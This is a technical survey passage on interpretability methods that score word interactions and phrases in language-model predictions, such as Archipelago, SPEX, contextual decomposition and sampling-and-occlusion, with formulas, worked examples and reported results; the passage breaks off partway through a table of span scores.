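The amount of computation depends on the number of points along the path. Janizek and colleagues usually needed fewer than 300, and often about 50, though larger models need more. Each point requires second derivatives, which a graphics processor can calculate in parallel. Methods that remove words need at least on the order of $n^2$ runs to cover all pairs of $n$ words. In their timing test, Integrated Hessians were slower than the alternatives when there were few features, but faster than methods that remove words when there were many.

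The activation function ReLU is made of straight segments, so its second derivative is zero and all interactions in a network that uses it seem to vanish. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without retraining the network.

They applied the method to two sentiment models and the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network was 97.6% confident that it was negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions help explain why DistilBERT classified the sentence correctly. As in the "bad" and "awful" example, DistilBERT also had positive interactions among several negative adjectives describing the same noun.

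### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separate the search for interactions from the scoring. Their method, Archipelago, measures the difference $\Delta_{ij}$ in just two contexts, with all other words present and with all other words absent. It squares both results and averages them:

$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Big[\Delta_{ij}\big(N\setminus\{i,j\}\big)^2+\Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)^2\Big]$$

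Testing all pairs in a text of $n \geq 5$ words takes $n^2+n+2$ model runs, because the pairs share most of their runs. A fourteen-word text needs 212 runs, while the exact Shapley interaction index needs 16,384.

Archipelago then joins overlapping pairs. If "not" interacts with "good", and "good" with "film", the three words form one group. The group's score is the target's value with only those words present, minus its value on the baseline. "Not good" has a group score of −1.5 and an interaction strength of 9, which is positive because of the squaring. The words in a group don't have to be adjacent. In one BERT example, the method linked the pieces of "lousy" with a distant "un".

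Archipelago can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other words are present and others are absent. Tsang and colleagues assume such cases are unlikely. On four artificial functions with forty inputs, their detector ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the Shapley interaction index was near chance on three. But they designed those functions around the contexts that Archipelago checks, so the comparison favours it.

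They also compared scores from a BERT sentiment model with human sentiment labels for phrases. The comparison covered each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores, and some methods could score only pairs of words.

| Score | Correlation with phrase labels |
| --- | --- |
| Archipelago's group score | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.74 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.29 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.13 |
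| Shapley interaction index | −0.02 |

Tsang and colleagues conclude that interactions are good for detecting groups but uninterpretable as attributions. The results support a narrower claim, because the labels rate the sentiment of a phrase. A phrase score should match that rating, but an interaction often shouldn't, as "bad" and "awful" illustrate. The summed word scores also did fairly well, so on this task they already contained much of the information in a phrase score.

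Archipelago remains in use as a point of comparison, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), a study of interactions in image classifiers.

### SPEX: a few interactions among many words

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so testing each one is impractical. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They rewrite the target's value on each masked text as a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set of words $T$:

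$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. The coefficient for a set of words $T$ is added if the text contains an even number of the words in $T$ and subtracted if it contains an odd number. For "not good", the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, 1 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of −3.

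SPEX finds the large coefficients without calculating all $2^n$ of them:

1. It runs the model on a set of masked texts, 256 in the main experiments, chosen according to a random pattern. A short Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, each combining the coefficients of many word sets. If large coefficients are rare, many sums contain only one.
2. It repeats the runs after switching certain words in every text, so that present words become absent and absent words become present. This reverses a coefficient's sign if its word set includes an odd number of the switched words.
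3. The signs over many such repeats identify the word set. Switching "never" reverses the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", for example, but switching both words doesn't. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code from digital communications, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums that contain it, which can isolate further coefficients, and continues until it finds no more.

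SPEX does this with three random patterns. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but it is large even for short texts. Inputs of 12 to 36 words take 21,504 runs at this setting, more than the 16,384 possible versions of a fourteen-word prompt. Inputs of about 1,000 words take 43,008.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A DistilBERT model classified film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from DROP, which requires operations such as counting and adding, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The units were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output on randomly masked texts that an explanation predicts. LIME scores only single units, while second-order Faith-Banzhaf also fits a score for every pair.

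| Task and input length | Model runs | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 512–1,013 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.73 | 0.61 | too costly |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.46 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 21,504–27,648 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
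| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

On the shorter inputs, scoring all pairs works about as well as SPEX, but SPEX still works when there are too many pairs to score. Its lead over LIME shrinks on the longest inputs, where even SPEX leaves a quarter to a half of the variation unexplained. SHAP often had an $R^2$ below zero, but Shapley values are designed to divide up the total effect, not to predict the output on randomly masked texts.

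Interactions can also suggest why a model answers wrongly. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering that instead. Scores for single words or phrases of adjacent words would not show this combination.

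In a more direct check on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may be a strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Removing this sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the sentence contains a reason for the correct answer.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) produces equally accurate explanations with about a tenth as many. It relies on a second regularity, that a word set with a large Fourier coefficient tends to contain smaller sets that also have large coefficients.

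ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Boosting adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A decision tree splits the texts by whether one word is present, then splits each branch by another word. It can therefore find "not good" by splitting first on "not", which affects the output, and then on "good", whose effect differs between the two branches. ProxySPEX calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 are usually enough.

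To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues take the $k$ largest coefficients and check whether the smaller sets are among them. The main measure is the direct subset rate. For each set, it is the fraction of the subsets with exactly one word removed that also appear in the top $k$, averaged over all $k$ sets. An appendix adds two more:

- The staircase rate is the share of sets that can be built up one word at a time, in at least one order, with every intermediate set in the top $k$.
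- The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all in the top $k$.

Suppose the top four sets are the empty set, "not", "film" and the pair "not" and "good". The list includes "not" on its own but not "good", so the pair counts ½ towards the direct subset rate. The other three sets count 1 each, which makes the rate 7/8. The staircase rate is 1, because one can build the pair by starting with "not" and adding "good". The strong hierarchy rate is 3/4.

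On 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, the direct subset rate stayed above 80% and the staircase rate was nearly 100%. The strong hierarchy rate was lower and fell somewhat as $k$ grew.

Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform itself. Suppose a target is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero dividend belongs to the group of all three, so no smaller group has an effect of its own. But the Fourier coefficients of the empty set, each word, each pair and the full group all have an absolute value of ⅛. High rates therefore don't prove that a phrase's parts have their own effects. They also explain why trees work well, since a tree needs some sign that a single word matters to make its first split.

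Butler and colleagues tested 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 DROP questions of the same length, 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. They used DistilBERT to classify the reviews and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to process the captions. For the questions, they report using 8-billion-parameter Llama models in the main text but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the appendix.

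The experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ model runs, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. In this range, ProxySPEX predicted the output about 15% to 25% better on average than LASSO, a linear model that scores only single units. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only near the top of the range. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX in about a third of the time on reviews and a fifth of the time on captions.

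The trees did worse on an artificial function with ten large five-way coefficients and no smaller ones. Such a function provides no basis for splitting on any single word. Users can detect this kind of failure by checking the trees' predictions on masked texts left out of training.

### Tests on formal languages

An explanation can predict a model's output well without finding the right interactions. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested this on small networks trained on artificial languages. The networks classified strings as valid or corrupted with 100% accuracy, so they must have learned the rules that determine which symbols should interact.

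In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In the other, two types of bracket must be correctly nested. For each relevant symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with the other symbols and recorded where its true partner ranked, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). Random scores would average about 0.5. The table gives results for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Transformers gave similar results.

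| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: valid strings | Identical symbols: corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
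| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The column headings name the baseline that replaced absent symbols. No method reliably recovered the structure when the baseline was zeros. The two Shapley indices recovered it perfectly or almost perfectly with every other baseline in the table. For the identical symbols, Integrated Hessians and Archipelago each scored perfectly with one baseline and worse than chance with another.

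The last column replaces each absent bracket with the same bracket of the other type, so "(" becomes "[". Changing both brackets of a matching pair leaves the string valid, while changing only one makes it invalid. This makes the true pairs stand out, but ordinary language has no equivalent replacement. Drawing replacements that fit the remaining brackets worked nearly as well, with 0.99 for both Shapley indices. For a language model, that would mean filling the gaps with plausible words, which requires a second model.

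Jumelet and Zuidema then studied a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted strongly with its parent in the grammatical tree. A subject's parent, for example, is its verb. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.75 with zeros as the baseline and 0.67 with padding tokens, while Integrated Hessians scored 0.58 and 0.52. Zeros were among the best baselines here but a poor one for the formal languages, so success on a small artificial task is weak evidence that the same settings suit a language model. The English result is also harder to interpret, because nobody knows how closely RoBERTa follows the grammatical tree.

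The English test excluded every sentence in which the tokenizer split a word, because the grammatical tree has one node per word but the interactions were between tokens. The results therefore don't cover the names and rare terms for which the choice of unit matters most. Merging each word's pieces before attribution would have kept these sentences in the test.

### Do the measures contradict each other?

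Interaction scores may depend more on the chosen formula than on the model. Suppose a target is 1 if three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Four measures give four different sets of scores for the words and pairs. For Integrated Hessians, the model multiplies three numbers that go from 0 to 1, and the pair scores include both directions. Faith-Shap finds the word and pair scores that best predict the target on masked texts, subject to completeness.

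| Measure | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value and interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

Requiring completeness doesn't single out one of the four, since three satisfy it. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) makes the more general point that completeness and the other standard axioms determine a unique index for single words but not for interactions.

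Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reply that the measures reflect the same interactions but distribute them differently. The dividends describe every interaction uniquely, and the only one here is among all three words. A list limited to words and pairs cannot include it, so each measure needs a rule for distributing its value to those smaller units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that users have to choose a measure according to their goal. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) likewise treats the choice between versions of completeness as dependent on context.

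The Shapley interaction index measures how much two words change each other's effect, averaged over contexts. Shapley-Taylor divides the whole effect while leaving each word only what it does alone. Faith-Shap finds the simple formula that comes closest to the model, and Integrated Hessians measure how much one word contributes to another's integrated-gradients score.

This reply is convincing for the first three measures. They give identical pair scores whenever no effect involves more than two words, as in "not good", so a disagreement between them indicates larger interactions. Checking whether they agree also takes little compute after a SPEX or ProxySPEX run, because all three can be calculated from the same Fourier coefficients. Integrated Hessians differ even for "not good", where they leave half of the interaction in the main effects, so they are harder to recommend to someone who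 wants to know only what the pair adds.

Differences in goals don't explain disagreements caused by the baseline. In Jumelet and Zuidema's tests, the same formula succeeded or failed depending on which baseline replaced the absent symbols.

For a short phrase, the user doesn't have to choose an index. Three words can be kept or removed in only eight combinations, so eight model runs give every dividend within the phrase, as long as the rest of the text stays fixed. The user still has to decide whether to keep or remove the rest of the text, and a single word can change the answer, as in "not only good".

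## How is a single phrase scored?

A user who knows where a phrase begins and ends can score it either by following its contribution through the network's internal states or by removing it from the text and measuring how the output changes. Most of the methods below date from 2018 to 2021, when researchers tested them on LSTMs and BERT-style classifiers.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs. After reading word $t$, an LSTM has a memory $c_t$, called the cell state, and an output $h_t$, called the hidden state:

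$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

All of these are lists of numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have values between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new content $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. Each gate depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, so words change each other's effects through these multiplications.

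The method splits every state into two parts, $c_t=\beta^c_t+\gamma^c_t$ and $h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$. The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ part is the remainder, which includes all interactions between the phrase and other words.

The first step at the forget gate is to divide the gate's value into four shares: $\ell_x$ for the current word, $\ell_\beta$ and $\ell_\gamma$ for the two parts of the previous hidden state, and $\ell_b$ for the bias, a learned constant. The gate applies a curved function to the sum of these four inputs, so their shares depend on the order in which they are added. Murdoch and colleagues average the shares over orders, as the Shapley value does, but always add the bias first because this improved their results.

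The second step is to multiply out the product:

$$f_t\odot c_{t-1}=(\ell_x+\ell_\beta+\ell_\gamma+\ell_b)\odot(\beta^c_{t-1}+\gamma^c_{t-1})$$

If the current word belongs to the phrase, the phrase's share is $(\ell_x+\ell_\beta+\ell_b)\odot\beta^c_{t-1}$. Everything else goes to the remainder, including $\ell_\gamma\odot\beta^c_{t-1}$, the phrase's own memory multiplied by the outside words' contribution to the gate.

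For example, if a single entry of the gate is 0.8, its shares might be 0.3 for the current word, 0.2 for the phrase, 0.2 for the remainder and 0.1 for the bias. If the old memory is 2.0, with 1.5 from the phrase and 0.5 from the remainder, the product is 1.6. The phrase keeps (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 1.5 = 0.9, and the remainder gets 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. Once the LSTM has read past the phrase, the current word's share also counts as outside influence, so with the same numbers the phrase would keep only (0.2 + 0.1) × 1.5 = 0.45.

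The input gate works the same way, except that the product of two biases goes to the remainder. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole because splitting it did not help. After the last word, $T$, they multiply $\beta_T$ by the classifier's weights $W$ to get the phrase's score, $W\beta_T$. Adding $W\gamma_T$ gives the model's full class score. If two phrases make up a whole text, their scores don't add up to the full class score, because their interaction goes to the remainder when either one is scored.

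Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on sentiment. In "used to be my favorite", it rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while older methods rated "favorite" as neutral or very negative. They also searched film reviews for passages that made up a third to two thirds of the text and had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Integrated gradients, summed over words, gave 87% of the positive passages a negative score. Contextual decomposition separated positive from negative passages best, reaching 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for a gradient method, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

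For negation, the interaction score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" was the phrase's score minus the scores of the negation and of the negated words. These interaction scores clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero.

### Which products belong to the phrase?

There is more than one way to sort the products. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) count fifteen products in the update of an LSTM's memory, and the original method assigns five of them to the phrase. They argue that this discards relevant information. In "The keys on the table are", the form of the verb depends on "keys", but the words in between help determine when the model should produce a verb. The original rule removes the effect of "keys" wherever those words control a gate.

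Their version credits the phrase with its own content even when outside words opened the gate, but not with outside content that passed through a gate the phrase opened. In the numerical example, this moves 0.3 from the remainder to the phrase, raising the phrase from 0.9 to 1.2. They also add the bias in every possible position, because always adding it first makes its share independent of the other inputs.

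They used this version to study an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. Its predictions of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, much more than its predictions of singular verbs did. The model apparently treats the singular as the default. A phrase score of zero can therefore mean that the model would have made the same prediction without the phrase.

*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) also describes dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error. Anyone who reports a contextual decomposition score should therefore state which products it includes.

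### Additive decomposition of recurrent networks

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, use a simpler bookkeeping called REAT. They treat each hidden state as a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the previous one plus new evidence. A phrase from word $q$ to word $r$ then has the score

$$S=W\Big[\Big(h_r-\prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j\odot h_{q-1}\Big)\odot\prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Big]$$

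The inner bracket is the state after the phrase minus what remains of the state before it. The last product is the fraction of this difference that remains at the end of the text. For example, suppose an entry of the state is 1.0 before the phrase and 2.0 after it. If the network keeps half of the old value across the phrase, and 60% of the difference remains at the end of the text, the phrase contributes (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.9.

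One run of the network produces all the values in the formula for every phrase. The rule is exact for the GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, but approximate for the LSTM, because Du and colleagues replace the LSTM's memory with its hidden state divided by its output gate.

A phrase score from REAT is the sum of the phrase's word scores, since the intermediate states cancel. The score can still reflect a negation, because the evidence added at each word depends on the words before it. In a review that an LSTM classified as negative, "does" counted against the prediction while "does n't serve up" counted strongly for it. But the sum doesn't show how much of the phrase's score comes from combining the words.

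Du and colleagues tested the scores on 142 two-part texts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. For the LSTM, the average drop was 0.318 with REAT and 0.253 with integrated gradients, the next best method. They did not compare REAT with contextual decomposition or with deletion of whole clauses. Deleting each clause in turn and choosing the one with the larger drop would have given the highest possible average, because the test measures that drop.

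### Integrated Directional Gradients

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, score the constituents of a sentence, which are the phrases in its grammatical tree:

1. For each constituent, the method measures the slope of the target when only that constituent's embeddings move from the baseline towards the input. It averages this slope along the path that integrated gradients use.
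2. It takes the absolute value and divides it by the total for all constituents. This is the constituent's own share.
3. A constituent's score is its own share plus the shares of all constituents inside it.

The first step gives the sum of the integrated-gradients scores of the constituent's tokens, apart from a scaling factor for the distance moved, because summing and merging agree for that method, as shown earlier. Only the second and third steps make the phrase score differ from a plain sum.

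Suppose two words have integrated-gradients scores of −2 and +0.5 and form a phrase with −1.5. Ignoring the scaling, the absolute values are 2, 0.5 and 1.5, so the shares are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The phrase's score is their sum, 1. This score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the phrase counts for or against the target. A constituent also never scores lower than a smaller one inside it, even if the added words cancel the smaller one's effect. Showing the sign from the first step next to the score would help with both problems.

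### Span occlusion

The simplest method is leave-one-out with the phrase treated as a single unit, which means replacing the whole phrase with padding or mask tokens and running the model again. The change in output is a clear measure of how much the model's result depends on that phrase in this particular text.

If a review has two enthusiastic phrases and either is enough for a confident prediction, each scores near zero, as redundant single tokens do, because removing one leaves the other. Occlusion's scores for the parts of a negated phrase are also easy to misread. In "not interesting", removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so "interesting" gets a negative score.

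Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score gives the interaction with the wrong sign, because each word score includes the full interaction. In the earlier "not good" example, the interaction is −3. Occlusion gives −1.5 for the phrase, −3.5 for "not" and −1 for "good", so the subtraction yields +3.

### Jin's two requirements

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, propose two requirements for phrase scores. The first is non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score should not be the sum of its words' scores. The second is context independence, which means that a phrase should have the same score in every sentence. They reason that calculating the interaction between two phrases requires scoring each phrase on its own, so neither score may depend on the other phrase. Such dependence can cause the sign error described above.

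The first requirement is too strict if taken literally, because some models add up the effects of words, and for them the sum is the right phrase score. A better requirement is that a score *can* differ from the sum when the words interact.

Contextual decomposition fails the second requirement, although it aims to isolate the phrase's own contribution. The failure occurs where the network applies a curved function such as tanh. With an input $\beta$ from the phrase and $\gamma$ from the rest, and leaving out the bias, the phrase's share is

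$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta)-\tanh(0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta+\gamma)-\tanh(\gamma)\big]$$

If $\beta$ is 1, this share is 0.76 when $\gamma$ is 0, 0.48 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 0.40 when $\gamma$ is 2. The phrase provides the same input each time, but its score depends on the other words. Words outside the phrase can also affect its score through the undivided output gate.

### Sampling and occlusion

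Jin and colleagues' sampling-and-occlusion method, SOC, removes the phrase in many different contexts:

1. A language model trained on similar texts generates replacements for the $N$ words next to the phrase. The phrase itself and more distant words stay.
2. The classifier scores the altered text with the phrase and again with padding in its place.
3. After repeating this for $K$ samples, the method averages the differences.

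$$\phi(p,x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[f\big(x^{(k)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}_{\setminus p}\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the phrase, $x^{(k)}$ is the original text with the $k$-th set of replacement neighbours, and $x^{(k)}_{\setminus p}$ is that text with padding in place of the phrase. Suppose the phrase is "interesting" in "The plot is not interesting", and three samples replace "not" with "truly", "quite" and "never". If the word changes the sentiment score by +2, +2 and −1, its SOC score is +1. In the original sentence, removing it might change the score by −1.

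Setting $N$ to zero gives plain span occlusion. As $N$ grows, the score moves from the phrase's effect in this sentence towards its typical effect. Jin and colleagues use $N=10$ and $K=20$ to balance quality and computation. Performance improved with more samples, but the benefit of a wider context levelled off, which suggests that words interact mostly with close neighbours.

Their sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) also applies the idea inside the network, replacing the half-and-half formula above with an average over sampled contexts.

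### Agreement with known importance

Jin and colleagues tested the scores on film reviews. They correlated word scores with the coefficients of a linear model, which has one fixed weight per word, and phrase scores with human sentiment ratings for each phrase in the reviews' grammatical trees. GradSHAP is an additive method related to integrated gradients, and "phrase alone" means running the classifier on the phrase by itself.

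| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Phrase alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Span occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

SOC clearly leads on BERT but barely leads on the LSTM. Contextual decomposition comes last in three of the four columns, even on an LSTM, the type of network Murdoch and colleagues designed it for. They had reported a word correlation of 0.76 on similar reviews, higher than for rival methods, but they used a different and more accurate LSTM. GradSHAP violates both requirements and still matches SCD on BERT phrases, so high agreement with phrase ratings doesn't require non-additive scores.

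The advantage of sampling also depends on the task. When BERT identified relations between people and organisations, plain occlusion reached a word correlation of 0.76 and SOC reached 0.80.

Running the classifier on the phrase alone takes little compute and gives a score fully independent of context, but it relies on the classifier behaving sensibly on isolated fragments. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary reviews plus single words with reversed labels. The LSTM remained as accurate on reviews, but this method's word correlation fell to −0.38, while SOC and SCD both stayed above 0.60.

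Human evaluators ranked four visualizations by how much each would make them trust the model. For BERT on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP and ACD, a variant of contextual decomposition that also builds trees of phrases. For an LSTM that identified relations, SCD ranked significantly higher than contextual decomposition and the phrase-alone method. These rankings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people may trust an explanation that matches their own understanding of a sentence even when the model works differently.

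### This sentence or a typical sentence?

Both reference measures are independent of context. A word has the same coefficient in every sentence, and a phrase's rating describes the phrase itself. The correlations therefore can't show whether a phrase score should also be independent of context. A method that perfectly measured each phrase's effect in its own sentence would correlate less well with these measures if the context changed that effect, so the low correlations for span occlusion don't show that it misdescribes the model.

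Context independence is a sensible requirement for seeing how a model builds meaning from parts. A reader can follow "interesting" as positive, "not" as negative, and the combination as negative. It also suits checks for general faults. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) used SOC during training to make a BERT classifier rely less on the names of social groups. The importance of those names fell, while that of words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. The typical effect of a name was the right thing to measure here, since a group's name shouldn't generally count as evidence of hate speech.

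But someone who asks why the model rejected a particular review needs the word's effect in that review. A typical score of +1 for "interesting" would be misleading if the word made the model's score for that review more negative. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes their method a global explanation, one that describes a model's average behaviour. The typical score also depends on the language model that supplies the contexts. A language model trained on film reviews will produce film-review contexts for "unpredictable", which may be praise for a plot but not for a car's steering.

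Du and colleagues used both quantities to investigate an error. An LSTM had classified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative, with 99.97% confidence. The scores for that sentence pointed to "terribly" as the main cause. Du and colleagues then looked at the word's scores across the data and found that it consistently counted as negative, much like "terrible", which showed that the problem was general.

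Both scores are worth reporting when compute allows, because the difference between them shows how much the context changes the phrase's effect. For "interesting" in the example above, that difference is −1 − 1 = −2.

### Access and computation

The table compares the work of scoring all 210 spans in a 20-word text, with $K=20$ for SOC. Integrated Directional Gradients scores only constituents, and the number of gradient runs it needs depends on the number of steps along the path.

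| Method | Access needed | Runs | Treatment of "not interesting" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual decomposition | weights and internal states | 210 decomposed runs | separate scores for the phrase and each word |
| REAT | hidden states and gates | 1 | phrase is the sum of its words |
| Integrated Directional Gradients | gradients | often 50 or more, shared by all phrases | size of the effect without its sign |
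| Span occlusion | outputs | 211 | "interesting" can score negative |
| SOC | outputs, plus a language model | 8,400, plus sampling | "interesting" usually scores positive |

SOC needs 40 runs per phrase, so it is practical for a few chosen phrases but slow for every span in a long text. Occluding a long phrase also leaves unnatural text. Jin and colleagues suggest filling the gap with words from a language model instead of padding, though they found no evidence that this improved the results.

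### Transformers and generative models

REAT's formula requires a state that the network updates word by word, so it doesn't apply to transformers. Contextual decomposition works for transformers if it has a rule for attention. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides one for both BERT-like and GPT-like models. An attention weight depends on the match between a query from the token that receives information and a key from the token that supplies it. The method splits the query and the key each into a phrase part and a remainder. The phrase's part of the match is the product of the two phrase parts, and all other products go to the remainder.

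For phrase scores, this rule can wrongly assign most of a phrase's attention weight to interactions. Suppose the last token of a prompt lies outside the phrase and gives 0.9 of its attention to a one-token phrase. In the first layer, the last token's query has no phrase part, so the phrase's part of every match is zero. The softmax, which turns matches into weights, then spreads the attention evenly. If ten tokens are visible, the rule assigns 0.1 of the 0.9 to the phrase and the other 0.8 to interactions. Jumelet and colleagues found the same problem with the LSTM's gates.

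Hsu and colleagues used the method to find circuits, the sets of attention heads that perform a particular task, and reduced the search from hours to seconds. They didn't use it to score phrases, so their success is no evidence about the quality of phrase scores.

Other decompositions keep the actual attention weights and treat them as constants, so a token gets credit for the content it supplies, regardless of which words caused the model to attend to it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares several decomposition methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. One of them, AttnLRP, instead passes half of the credit through the attention weights to the tokens that determined them. All of these methods divide the model's output additively, so summing over a phrase's tokens gives a score for the phrase but no separate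 score for the interaction between them.

*DePass* also holds the attention weights fixed, and its experiments include Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. It lets users define their own components, so a phrase could be one component and the rest of the text another. However, its main version uses a softmax to divide each neuron's output among the components, so a phrase's share depends on how many components there are. If a neuron responds to none of the eighteen tokens in a prompt, a two-token phrase gets 2/18 of the neuron's output when every token is a component, but half of it when there are only two components. Scoring each token separately and summing the scores for the phrase avoids this jump.

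SOC needs only a model's outputs, so its formula isn't limited to classifiers. For a generative model, the target would be the log-probability of a fixed continuation, and any good language model could supply the replacement contexts. The user would have to check that the continuation still makes sense after the replacements, because otherwise the score would be based on texts where the model would never write that continuation.

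Span occlusion transfers most easily to phrases, and researchers now use it as a standard that faster methods try to approximate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns to use the attention weights of a model's heads to predict the effect of removing a passage. Its attributions are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. But because AT2 learns to predict the effect of removal in the given text, its scores, like occlusion scores, depend on context and are low for redundant passages.

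## How are phrases found and arranged in a hierarchy?

A 20-word text has 210 spans, too many to show. A hierarchical explanation selects some of them and arranges them in a tree, with single words at the bottom and the whole text at the top. If every step joins two spans, the tree for 20 words has only 39 spans, including the words. An algorithm can build the tree by joining words from the bottom up or by cutting the text from the top down, or it can take the spans from a grammatical parse.

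The four-word sentence "not a good film" shows how the results differ. The target is the model's score for "negative review", and all numbers are invented. "Not" scores +0.5 alone, "good" scores −2, and "a" and "film" score 0. "Not" and "good" have an interaction of +3, "good" and "film" one of +0.4, and "a" and "good" one of +0.1. Adding up the word scores and interactions inside each span gives its score:

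| Span | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "not a" | 0.5 |
| "a good" | −1.9 |
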